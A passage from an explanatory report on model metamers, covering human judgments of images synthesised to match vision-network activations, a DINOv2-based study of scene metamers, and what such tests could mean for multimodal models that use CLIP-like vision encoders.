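Twenty-five people sorted the resulting images into 12 categories. Images from an adversarially trained network were easier to recognise overall than those from a standard network. As the search moved to deeper layers, however, they became harder to recognise, while the standard network's images became easier. The advantage of adversarial training therefore shrank for the high-level differences that matter most for recognising objects. The method keeps only one unit roughly constant, a far weaker constraint than matching a whole layer. In one test on 77 units of the adversarially trained network, activation fell by an average of 34 per cent.

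*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) used a newer vision network, DINOv2, to make natural-looking pictures. Participants looked freely at a photograph while a camera tracked their eyes. An image generator then built a new scene from DINOv2's features of the places they had looked at and of a blurred copy of the whole photograph. After a five-second pause, the second picture appeared for 200 milliseconds. The 45 participants called 29.4 per cent of these generated scenes the same as the original, compared with 27.7 per cent of scenes built from randomly chosen places. The difference was not significant.

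These scenes are metamers for people under the experiment's conditions, but they are not collisions in DINOv2, because the generator did not have to reproduce the original's activations. The result shows that people also treat different natural pictures as the same after a brief look and a short delay, so a fair comparison with a network has to specify the task and the viewing time.

The studies with human judges offer only limited evidence about current multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. Of the networks Feather and colleagues tested, those from CLIP are the most closely related to these models. Many multimodal models pass a picture through a vision network and give its output to a language model, so if two pictures produce the same output, the language model cannot tell them apart. A metamer test on that output would show whether people can still recognise pictures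 generated to produce the same output as a natural picture.
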